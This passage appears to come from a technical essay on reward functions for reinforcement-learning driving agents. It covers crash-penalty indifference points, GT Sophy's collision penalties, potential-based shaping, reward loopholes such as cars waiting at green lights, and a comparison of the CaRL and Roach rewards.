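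Most of the fault probably lies in the training rather than the reward, because the car also failed to reach the goal, the one thing that was heavily rewarded. Even on empty streets with a single turn, it arrived only 34% of the time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point to the lack of an extensive search for good training settings, and to training that was short by the standards of the field (10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving).

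Collisions with pedestrians were less frequent, with 17.8 km between them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large negative reward for hitting pedestrians might explain this. But the reward formula has no separate term for pedestrians, and CARLA's pedestrians try to get out of the way of cars, which could explain much of the difference.

### The same penalty in different rewards

The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates for six of the nine rewards. CIRL, Liang and colleagues' 2018 system, combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

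| Reward | Penalty for hitting a vehicle or obstacle | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min and colleagues | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| CIRL | 100 for a vehicle, 50 for other objects | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Isele and colleagues | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
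| LeTS-Drive | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71. That looks like a misprint, since both the formula and their later results imply about −2,342.)

Three of these rewards deduct 10 points for a crash, but crashing is worse than staying parked under only some of them. Isele and colleagues' car can earn at most 1 point for crossing the junction, so a crash loses at least ten times what it could gain. Chen and colleagues' car earns about 49 points per second at its best speed, so it makes up for a crash in a fifth of a second. CIRL's penalty is 100 points, but its car earns 600 points per second at 60 km/h. The effect of a penalty depends on how much the car earns by driving, which is why *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* calls a manually chosen penalty hard to interpret.

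A reward can also fail the test by penalizing parking too heavily. Wang and colleagues' reward subtracts points for every second the car spends below its desired speed. Over the six minutes allowed for a one-kilometre route, the parked car ends up with −3,711 points, far worse than the 175 for the crash.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Isele and colleagues' reward and LeTS-Drive's both pass the test of ranking a guaranteed crash below staying at home, but this test is easy to pass. Real driving involves a small chance of a crash, so it matters more how small that chance must be before setting off has a higher expected reward than staying at home.

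Suppose the car completes its drive with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. Setting off and staying parked are equally good when

G_idle = p·G_success + (1 − p)·G_crash

where the three Gs are the returns for parking, completing the drive and crashing. Writing G_idle on the left as p·G_idle + (1 − p)·G_idle and collecting terms gives

p/(1 − p) = (G_idle − G_crash)/(G_success − G_idle)

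The left side is the number of completed drives per crash at this *indifference point*. The top of the fraction on the right is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the bottom is what it gains by arriving. The drive that ends in the crash also covers half a route, so the distance per crash is p/(1 − p) + 0.5 route lengths.

Here is an example with easy numbers. The reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 per step. A parked car waits out 100 steps and scores −1. A successful drive takes 50 steps and scores 0.5. A crash comes after 25 steps and costs a further 10, for a total of −10.25. Then

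p/(1 − p) = (−1 + 10.25)/(0.5 + 1) = 6.17

and adding the half route gives one crash per 6.7 route lengths. If the car crashes less often than that, the reward favours driving. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the indifference point to one crash per 66.7 route lengths. In this example the other numbers happen to cancel, and the answer is always the penalty divided by 1.5.

The indifference point also moves when the designer changes a term unrelated to safety. For example, a designer might double the time penalty to −0.02 per step because the car drives too slowly, which makes waiting less attractive. If the crash penalty stays at 10, the indifference point moves from one crash every 6.7 route lengths to one every 4.75.

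For the two published rewards that passed the first test, the indifference points are one crash per 0.11 km (Isele and colleagues) and one per 1.02 km (LeTS-Drive). The other seven have no such point, because they favour driving at any crash rate. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. As a deliberately low standard, they estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. They took the crash rate for that age group, the highest of any, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at or above a blood alcohol level of 0.08. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than this standard. LeTS-Drive, the strictest, would still favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

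The comparison isn't entirely fair. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. LeTS-Drive's task takes place on maps 40 metres across, each with a crowded junction or bend, where any driver would crash more often per kilometre than on a motorway. Simulators also count light contact that nobody would report to the police. These differences might explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. A trained car may also crash less often than the indifference point implies, because that point only marks where the reward starts to favour not driving at all, and the car still earns more by finishing the route.

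A factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager crashes roughly once per 2,000 km. The example reward gives 1 for reaching the goal. On a one-kilometre route, it would need a crash penalty of about 3,000 to set the standard at that crash rate, and about 110,000 to set it at a sober teenager's.

### The car that refuses to move

Knox and colleagues themselves raise an objection to penalties of that size. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes most of the time. If crashes are penalized very heavily, the algorithm will correctly learn that a car this bad at driving should stay where it is. The car then stops gathering experience and never improves.

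Under the example reward with a crash penalty of 1, driving earns more than parking once the car completes one drive in seven. The required completion rate rises to 86% with a penalty of 10, 98.5% with 100, and 99.95% with 3,000. No beginner meets the last three thresholds, although it might still improve if it finds safer ways of driving before it learns to stay parked.

The reward with the 200-point crash penalty has only a mild penalty for leaving the lane, because with an excessive one the car tended to sit still until the episode ended. It also subtracts 0.1 points per step to keep the car moving. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) reports that the car also crawls or stops if the weight on keeping to the desired speed is too small, even when the collision penalty is unchanged.

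Over-caution can come from the training data too. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained cars on stored driving data that included some samples ending in a collision or in leaving the road. Cars trained without these failures never learned to avoid other vehicles and crashed after about five seconds. When the data contained too many failures, the cars became overly cautious and struggled to reach high speeds. They performed best when about 30% of the samples were failures.

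Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but don't think a lenient reward is the answer. The reward function should define good driving, which doesn't depend on the learner's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or phasing the penalty in. To phase it in, the designer first chooses a crash penalty that reflects an acceptable real-world risk. Training starts with a much smaller penalty, which rises as the car improves and reaches the chosen value by the end.

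This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list a demonstration as future work. Ending the episode at a crash already has a similar, unplanned effect, because the better the car drives, the more future reward it loses by crashing. But that loss stops growing once the car can finish the route, when it is still far smaller than the penalties that human standards would require.

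### Gran Turismo Sophy and the definition of a collision

The penalties discussed so far treat a collision as an event that either happens or doesn't. On a busy road, someone is usually at fault, so a designer has to decide whether to penalize the car for collisions that other drivers cause. Sony AI's work on a racing game gives the most detailed account of what happens under different choices.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that races in Gran Turismo Sport on the PlayStation 4. Four copies of it raced against four of the world's best players, losing by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and winning by 104 to 52 in October. GT Sophy is rewarded for progress and for gaining on opponents, with penalties for leaving the track, touching walls and hitting other cars. A collision does not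 end the episode. GT Sophy learns with a variant of soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience for much longer than PPO can.

Racing drivers can't avoid all contact, and one who always gives way will lose. Human judges, called stewards, decide which collisions deserve a penalty. The program received data from the game on when two cars had touched, but not on whose fault it was.

Sony AI's team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. According to *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), this made the car too cautious. It sometimes braked unnecessarily near opponents and gave way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained a version with very large collision penalties. That car pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round alone.

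Next, they tried to penalise only the collisions that the car had caused. They did not have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the car hit opponents without a penalty. About a week before the July races, in a test against expert players at the game's developer, the cars shoved opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The players said the cars would be disqualified from a real event.

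The final reward combined both approaches. It had three collision penalties, which added up:

- A small fixed penalty for any contact, regardless of fault.
- A penalty for running into the car in front, proportional to the square of the difference in speed. A bump at a difference of 20 km/h costs four times as much as one at 10 km/h.
- On the fastest track, Sarthe, a further fixed penalty for contact that was probably the car's own fault, such as sideswiping an opponent on a straight.

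The penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, because every collision now reduced the reward. The other two penalized bad collisions heavily without discouraging ordinary close racing. Wurman and colleagues had earlier tried raising only the general penalty at Sarthe, which made the car drive very cautiously.

The GT Sophy researchers also tested agents trained without some or all of the collision penalties. In four-against-four races at Sarthe, these agents were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The final version of GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

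Sony AI's results give some support to Knox and colleagues' reply about cars that refuse to move. A general collision penalty made the early cars timid, yet the final cars had one too and raced confidently. Sony AI attributes the change partly to larger networks, better algorithms and better information about opponents, which let the car run close to others without hitting them, so the penalty no longer discouraged it from getting close. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the team changed many things at once, including the reward.

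The opponents used in training also affected how often cars collided and how competitive they were. Sony AI trained cars against three sets of opponents and raced them all against the October version of GT Sophy. Cars that had trained only against the game's own, less varied drivers caused many collisions. Cars that had trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ended in contact, so they kept their distance and were not very competitive. The cars with the fewest collisions and the best competitive results had trained against a mixture of the game's drivers and well-behaved earlier versions of GT Sophy, which the team had selected by hand.

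## Reward terms that guide how the car drives

Rewards for arriving and penalties for crashing come late, so designers often add terms that give feedback sooner. A car that starts to drift may take three seconds, or thirty actions, to hit the kerb. If it loses a little reward for each time step it is away from the lane centre, the first bad steering action lowers the reward almost at once.

Designers add terms for heading, target speed and distance to other cars to give the car feedback before it leaves its lane or crashes. A car that points ten degrees away from the road may still be in its lane, but it will soon leave it. A car two metres behind a lorry at 80 km/h is in danger of hitting it. According to Li and colleagues, rewards for lane keeping and car following usually centre on a desired speed.

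These terms all guide how the car drives, and guidance that suits most roads can be wrong on some. So it would be useful to know when a designer can add such terms without changing which policy is best.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer, the potential-based rewards mentioned earlier. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

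F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step. Whatever potential the designer picks, the best policies stay the same.

Adding up the term over an episode of T steps shows why. With each step discounted as usual, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate distances did in the progress reward, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. The shaping term therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect how the policies rank.

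*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives the proof for single actions. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best and a nearly best policy stays nearly best. The proof also suggests how to choose the potential. If Φ(s) equaled the best policy's expected return from s, the best achievable expected return in the shaped task would be zero from every state, and learning would be easy. Nobody knows that function in advance, but a rough estimate, such as minus the expected number of steps to the goal, may still help.

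Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of future reward. This fits the textbook advice, which Knox and colleagues repeat, to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or value function rather than the reward.

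The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode matters for driving, because a drive can end in several ways. Suppose Φ is minus the remaining distance in metres, with no discounting. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route has collected 500 points from shaping. On the last step the potential goes from −500 to zero, which gives the car another 500 points. The shaping is neutral because every drive on this route gets 1,000 points from it, however the drive ends. Any preference for arriving has to come from the rest of the reward. The progress rewards described earlier leave out the points added on the last step, so they favour cars that get further. This makes them part of the task rather than neutral guidance.

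*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added term can change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about how the environment works. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace potential-based shaping back to Porteus in 1975 and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

### Passing a parked van

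A plain lane-centring penalty is not potential-based. Suppose the car loses 0.5 points per step for each metre it is from the lane centre. To pass a van parked in the lane, the car moves 2 metres to the side over ten steps, stays there for thirty, and moves back over ten. The potential-based alternative uses the same quantity as its potential, so Φ is −0.5 times the distance from the centre. Without discounting, the totals for the two terms are as follows.

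| Stage | Steps | Plain penalty | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move out | 10 | −5.5 | −1 |
| Drive past | 30 | −30 | 0 |
| Move back | 10 | −4.5 | +1 |
| Total | 50 | −40 | 0 |

A car that stops behind the van, in the middle of its lane, gets zero from either term. If the rest of the trip is worth 30 points, the plain penalty makes passing worth −10, so the car does better by sitting behind the van until the episode ends. With the potential-based term, passing is worth the full 30.

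If the designer cut the coefficient to a tenth of its value, passing the van would lose only 4 points, but passing a stretch of roadworks that takes ten times as long would lose about 31, so the same problem would occur there.

The potential-based term can help the car discover lane keeping, but it cannot make driving in the lane centre score higher overall if the rest of the reward doesn't depend on lane position. A car that drives the whole route a metre off centre loses half a point when it moves over and regains it when the episode ends. A designer who wants the car to stay near the centre, say because passengers feel safer there, has to add a term for this to the main reward and accept the trade-offs.

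Potential-based shaping is not certain to improve learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with plain shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but their coefficients were easier to set because the results depended less on their size. According to the paper, most successful robotics work has used plain shaping, which lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping offers.

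### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

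This is the same loophole as with the missed motorway exit. If a car earned one point for each metre it moved closer to a distant goal and lost none for moving away, a lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres would earn about 40 points, so 25 laps would earn about as much as driving straight to a goal one kilometre away.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 points for every forward move along the row. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. If a backward move also loses the 3 bonus points, as it would under a potential, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added the bonus.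 Ng and colleagues showed that several well-known failures of shaping come from rewards that are not potential-based.

Reward terms meant to guide a car can also make it stand still. Plessen (2017), in *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing*, considered a common type of reward for manoeuvring a car into a given position. At every step, the car loses points for its distance from the target and for the difference between its heading and the target heading. Suppose the car is already in the right place but has to turn through 90 degrees. It can't rotate on the spot, so it must drive away first, which adds a distance penalty to the heading penalty. If the episode is short enough, the best policy under this reward is to stand still, because completing the manoeuvre loses more points in total.

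Plessen preferred a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the target, with an infinite penalty for crashing. This reward alone was not enough for learning when the car also had to arrive at a set speed, so he added limits on the car's speed that tightened as it approached the target. These limits guided the car by restricting its actions instead of changing its reward.

### Shaping in published driving rewards

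Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and thought another two arguably did. These rewards encouraged behaviour such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, avoiding lane changes, and steering straight at all times. Each of these behaviours is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

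Eight of the 13 were among the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping left the best policies unchanged, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward. Classifying terms as shaping involves some judgement, because when designers don't state the true reward, others have to guess which terms belong to it.

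The failure to separate the true reward from shaping matters because trade-offs mean different things in the two. Suppose the true reward includes fuel costs and collisions, with sensible coefficients. A car that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash has made a good trade, but one that accepts a slightly higher crash risk to stay in the lane centre has given up some safety for something meant only as a hint. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the car can reach, and a designer who watches only early training would see just the benefit.

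Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return from each. A designer could then see whether a new shaping term had raised the true return or only the shaped one.

### Keeping to the middle of the track

One of the two papers that acknowledged shaping also described its side effects. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained a car in the rally game World Rally Championship 6, using camera images and the car's speed. They started from an existing reward, v·cos α, which is the car's speed in the direction of the road. Here v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the road. This reward did not penalize the heading of a car sliding along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road.

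Jaritz and colleagues therefore tried three rewards that also use d, the distance from the middle of the road. In the formulas below, w is the width of the road.

| Reward | Formula | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | v·cos α | None |
| Distance | v·(cos α − d) | Penalty grows from the centre outwards |
| Margin | v·(cos α − max(d − w/2, 0)) | No penalty until the car leaves the road |
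| Sigmoid | v·(cos α − 1/(1 + e^(−4(d − w/2)))) | Penalty rises smoothly around the road edge |

They compared the four on a single track. The car hit something 9.2 times per kilometre with the original reward and 2.3 times with the distance reward, while its average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. Some of the improvement may come from the lower speed, since Jaritz and colleagues also found that slower driving led to fewer crashes. But a 14% reduction in speed seems too small to account for a fourfold drop in collisions.

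All three new rewards led to far fewer hits than the original, but the margin reward did worst of the three. This is some evidence against the view that rewards should measure only outcomes, because the margin reward comes closest to doing that. It lets the car use the full width of the road and penalises it only for leaving. Jaritz and colleagues suggest that this reward is harder to optimise because it is constant across the road, so a car drifting towards the edge gets no signal before it leaves.

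The distance reward also had a drawback. Racing drivers cut to the inside of a bend because it is faster, but the trained car didn't. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this partly to poor anticipation and partly to the car always trying to stay in the middle of the track. The reward encourages the car to stay there. For a car pointing straight along the road, the reward is v·(1 − d), so moving 0.2 units off centre cuts it by a fifth, and the car would have to go 25% faster to make up for it.

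### Matching a computed speed, position and heading

*End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), the other paper that acknowledged shaping, introduced a design that many later CARLA systems copied. Its reward compares the car's speed, position and heading with desired values at every step. The desired speed is normally 40 km/h. It falls steadily to zero as the car approaches a red light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and returns to 40 km/h when the way is clear. The car earns 1 point per step for matching the desired speed exactly.

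The position term is zero in the middle of the lane and falls to −1 at 2 metres, where the episode ends. With only these two terms, the cars weaved from side to side because small swings around the centre earned almost as much as driving straight. Toromanoff and colleagues added the heading term to stop the weaving.

Roach uses a similar reward. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, give it as the sum of five terms:

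| Term | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − \|s − s_desired\| / 6, with speeds in m/s |
| Position | −0.5 × distance from the route's centre line, in metres |
| Heading | −1 × angle to the route, in radians |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changed by more than 0.01 |
| End of episode | −1 − s for a collision, red light or stop sign; −1 for leaving the route or standing still for over 90 seconds |

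For example, a car on a clear road might be travelling at 4 m/s, 0.4 metres off centre, at an angle of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), while adjusting its steering. It earns 0.67 for speed and loses 0.2 for being off centre, 0.05 for the angle and 0.1 for the steering adjustment. The total is about 0.32, compared with 1 for a perfect step.

The desired speed on a clear road is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). A car travelling at 12 m/s earns no reward for its speed, even where that speed would be safe and legal. Hand-written rules set the target speed, and the car earns the most reward by matching it. Jaeger and colleagues compare this to imitation learning, because the car learns to copy the rules. If the rules set the wrong speed, a car that follows them earns more than one that drives better.

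Zhang and colleagues found two such mistakes in their own system. On motorways, Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the obstacle detector used in training had counted them as being in the way. Roach also tended to collide after turning right, because the detector covered a sector of about 40 degrees and missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. The desired speed therefore stayed high when the car should have slowed down. Zhang and colleagues recommended a better detector or a less artificial reward.

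The position term has the same weakness. A route-planning program chooses the lane and where to change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the planned path. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the car therefore can't choose a lane to suit the traffic. If the target lane is occupied at the planned spot, the car has to stop and wait, even on a motorway. Often it didn't stop, and collided with a vehicle in the target lane.

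### Waiting at green lights

The speed term also creates the loophole mentioned earlier, in which a car waits through a green light for the next red. One of Jaeger and colleagues' cars had learned to do this after about 2 million training steps.

Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10. (Toromanoff and colleagues report that CARLA's lights are green about a quarter of the time.) At ten steps per second, a car that never moves earns 300 points during each red phase, because its desired speed is zero, and nothing during each green phase, because its desired speed is 6 m/s. It averages 0.75 points per step with no risk of a crash, compared with 0.32 for the car driving at 4 m/s in the example above.

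A perfect driver would earn 1 point per step, more than it would earn by waiting, but a car that drives badly can earn more by waiting than by driving. The table shows the discounted returns from the speed term and crash penalty alone, with γ = 0.99, the value used for Roach.

| What the car does at a green light | Return |
|---|---|
| Drives on at 4 m/s and crashes after 4 seconds | 19 |
| Waits, with all 10 seconds of green remaining | 35 |
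| Drives on at 4 m/s and never crashes | 67 |
| Waits, with 2 seconds of green remaining | 79 |

An agent early in training that would soon crash does better by waiting through the whole green phase. Once it can drive safely at 4 m/s, it does better by setting off if the light has just turned green, but by waiting if the light is about to turn red.

This matches what Jaeger and colleagues saw later in training. Many of their cars no longer waited at green lights but still slowed down as they approached one. In one case, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s near the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to reach the light during its next red phase.

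Roach's rule against standing still for more than 90 seconds does little to prevent this. A car that has already waited 30 seconds is still a minute away from the penalty, and at γ = 0.99 one point of reward that far ahead is discounted to about 0.002.

Turning the speed term into a potential would remove the net reward for waiting at a red light, because the car would gain a point when the light turned red and lose it when the light turned green. But the car would also have no lasting reason to match the desired speed, so the designer would need another term, such as progress along the route, to make it drive.

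### What guidance made possible

There is a good practical case for shaping despite these faults. Jaeger and colleagues, who argue for simpler rewards, acknowledge that earlier simple rewards had worked only where nothing else was moving, such as on an empty road. They credit Toromanoff and colleagues with being the first to train a driving policy from scratch by reinforcement learning in CARLA traffic that reacts to the car.

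To test how much the speed term contributed, Toromanoff and colleagues fixed the desired speed at 40 km/h everywhere. The episode still ended, with a penalty of 1 point, if the car ran a red light or hit someone. In principle, the car could have learned to brake from that alone, but it hardly did.

| Desired speed | Junctions crossed | Lights passed legally | Pedestrians passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
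| Adapts to lights and obstacles | 76% | 98% | 82% |
| Always 40 km/h | 50% | 31% | 42% |

A car that ignored the lights would pass about 25% of them legally. The comparison is slightly biased against simple rewards, because the fixed version removed the guidance and also rewarded the wrong behaviour. It gave the full reward for driving towards a red light at 40 km/h and none for stopping. A fairer test would have replaced the speed term with one for progress along the route.

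On the hardest task in CARLA's original benchmark, driving through a town with traffic, Toromanoff and colleagues' car succeeded every time in the town used for training. The reinforcement learning driver released with CARLA in 2017 succeeded 7% of the time. The improvement wasn't due to the reward alone, because they also trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand to recognise things like traffic lights and lane markings. Without that step, their cars crossed fewer than 10% of junctions, even with the full reward.

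Both teams used modest computing power. Toromanoff and colleagues ran each of these tests for 20 million steps on three copies of the simulator, or about three weeks of simulated driving. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach for 10 million steps in 32 hours on one graphics processor. When a simulator is slow and a team can run only a few million steps, a reward that scores every action may be the only kind that produces a usable driver. This advantage may not hold in larger training runs, since Roach's reward was the one that produced cars that could barely drive when Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch size.

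## A single progress reward, tested against a many-term reward

A detailed reward helps when the simulator is slow and training is short. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to train for much longer, which meant running many copies of CARLA at once and using large mini-batches. Roach's reward failed with larger mini-batches, so they designed the CaRL reward, which gives the car points only for progress along its route.

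### The reward formula

At each step, the car receives

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each p is a *soft penalty factor* between 0 and 1 that equals 1 while the car obeys the corresponding rule.

| Soft penalty | Factor | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 | 1 step |
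| Straying from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking | 1 step |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | 1 step |
| Being on course to hit something within a second | 0.5 | 500 steps |
| Discomfort | 1, minus a twelfth for each of six limits exceeded | 500 steps |

The six comfort limits cover acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and turning.

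More serious violations end the episode. These are collisions, leaving the drivable area, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra penalty, which is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

The table below applies the formula to a one-kilometre route with ten steps per second and a speed limit of 30 km/h.

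| Step | Progress | Factor | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at 30 km/h | 0.083 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Speeding, at 34 km/h | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Crashing, at 30 km/h | 0.083 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.96 |

The route contains only 100 points, so a speeding car can't recover the points it loses. If it drove the whole way at 34 km/h, it would finish with 50 points. Driving even faster would not help, because above the limit the factor falls more quickly than progress rises.

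Most of the loss from a crash comes from the episode ending. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, a long stretch of clean driving ahead is worth about 8.3 points. A crash forfeits that reward, for a total loss of about 9.3 points including T. A near miss halves the reward for the next 50 seconds, a loss of about 4.1 points.

CaRL fails Knox and colleagues' basic test, because a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and a car that stays parked gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty T small, so that a policy that crashes constantly early in training still gains by setting off. CARLA's Driving Score also ranks the crashed car higher. A car that hits another vehicle halfway and goes no further scores 50 × 0.60 = 30, and the parked car scores 0.

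### Why the penalties multiply

Until the episode ends, no step can earn less than zero, which is what a stationary car earns. The soft penalties can therefore make driving less rewarding, but never worse than standing still. For example, a car stuck behind a parked van can pass it by driving 40 metres in the oncoming lane. It earns nothing for those 40 metres, which loses it 4 of the route's 100 points, and then earns at the full rate again. If it waits behind the van, it loses the points for the whole remaining route. If the lane penalty were instead summed with the other reward terms, waiting could be the better choice.

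One weakness of multiplying is that a factor only matters while the car is making progress. A car that brakes violently to a halt would lose little from a comfort penalty lasting one step, because it is about to earn nothing anyway. Making the penalty last 500 steps fixes this but creates another possible loophole, since the car could stand still for 50 seconds until the penalty expires and then drive on for the full reward. Discounting closes this loophole because, at γ = 0.99, a wait of 500 steps removes more than 99% of the value of all later rewards. The car does much better by driving on immediately for half the reward.

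Each factor also has less effect when another has already reduced the reward. Speeding by 4 km/h normally halves the car's reward. If a near miss has already halved it, the same speeding removes only a quarter of the full amount, and in an oncoming lane, where the reward is already zero, it removes nothing.

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) built on CaRL's code but added most of the criteria together to avoid this problem. It kept every reward for ordinary driving proportional to progress, including those for matching a target speed and heading, so a parked car can't collect them. But its penalties for jerky driving and unsafe speeds do not depend on progress, and an unskilled driver could lose more to these than it earns. To stop the car from learning to stand still, *MILER* started the penalties low and raised them over the first 2% of training, much as Knox and colleagues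 had proposed.

The trained policy drove two real vehicles a total of 17.3 km on a test track at up to 33.6 km/h, without human intervention. That is encouraging for progress-based rewards, which Jaeger and colleagues had tested only in simulation. But the training included no moving traffic, and the study included no comparison with a different reward.

### Three design principles

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for designing the reward. The total reward is finite, which rules out endless loops. The reward specifies what the car should do, not how to do it. The best possible drive under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's metric.

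CaRL is less strict than the others about leaving out guidance on how to drive. It has no rule-based planner to compute a desired speed, but its lane-centre factor does guide how the car drives. Without this factor, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes and treated the road as one open surface. Jaeger and colleagues included it to make the driving look natural, which an outcome-only reward would not do.

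The principle about the metric applies only to perfect drives. A car that completes its route without breaking any rule gets a reward of 100 and a Driving Score of 100. For imperfect drives, the two can differ widely. The Driving Score does not penalise speeding, so a car that drives 4 km/h over the limit for the whole route and makes no other mistake still scores 100, but its reward is only 50.

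### Two rewards at two mini-batch sizes

Jaeger and colleagues compared the CaRL reward with Roach's on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of one to two kilometres. Each route has 5 to 21 staged hazards, and other vehicles drive at up to 80 km/h. The team trained five cars from different random seeds for each combination of reward and mini-batch size, and tested each car three times. The table gives the average Driving Score and the standard deviation across the five cars.

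| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the usual mini-batch size of 256, the elaborate reward produced the better driver, which agrees with the earlier finding that simple rewards give too little feedback in traffic. Increasing the size to 1,024 improved the simple reward's results and worsened the elaborate reward's, so that the simple reward produced the better driver. Both changes are large compared with the variation between seeds, so these opposite effects seem reliable.

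The evidence that CaRL's reward is better overall is much weaker. With each reward at its better mini-batch size, CaRL leads by 38 to 34, a gap that could easily be chance with five cars per reward. On this evidence, a team limited to 10 million training steps would have little reason to prefer either reward, though CaRL's results varied less from seed to seed.

### Why the ranking might have reversed

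With the larger mini-batch, the cars trained with the Roach reward stayed still on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane loses nothing for position or heading, though it misses out on the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues describe this behavior as a local optimum.

The worked example in the table shows why a beginner might get stuck there under one reward and not the other. The beginner drives at 1 m/s on a clear road, one metre off centre in a 3.5-metre lane, pointing about 11 degrees off course and constantly adjusting its steering.

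| Behaviour on a clear road | Roach reward per step | CaRL reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the lane centre | 0 | 0 |
| Creeping along badly | −0.63 | 0.004 |
| Driving well at 6 m/s | 1 | 0.06 |

Under Roach's reward, a policy's first clumsy attempts at driving earn less than standing still, and it scores well only once it drives fairly competently. Under CaRL, even clumsy progress earns a small reward. PPO in this set-up rescales its advantages before each update, so the overall size of the reward matters much less than which actions do better than others.

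The local optimum exists at both mini-batch sizes, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. Jaeger and colleagues' hypothesis about noise would explain it if small mini-batches add enough noise to move the policy away from standing still and large ones don't. But the experiment did not measure the noise or vary it separately from mini-batch size.

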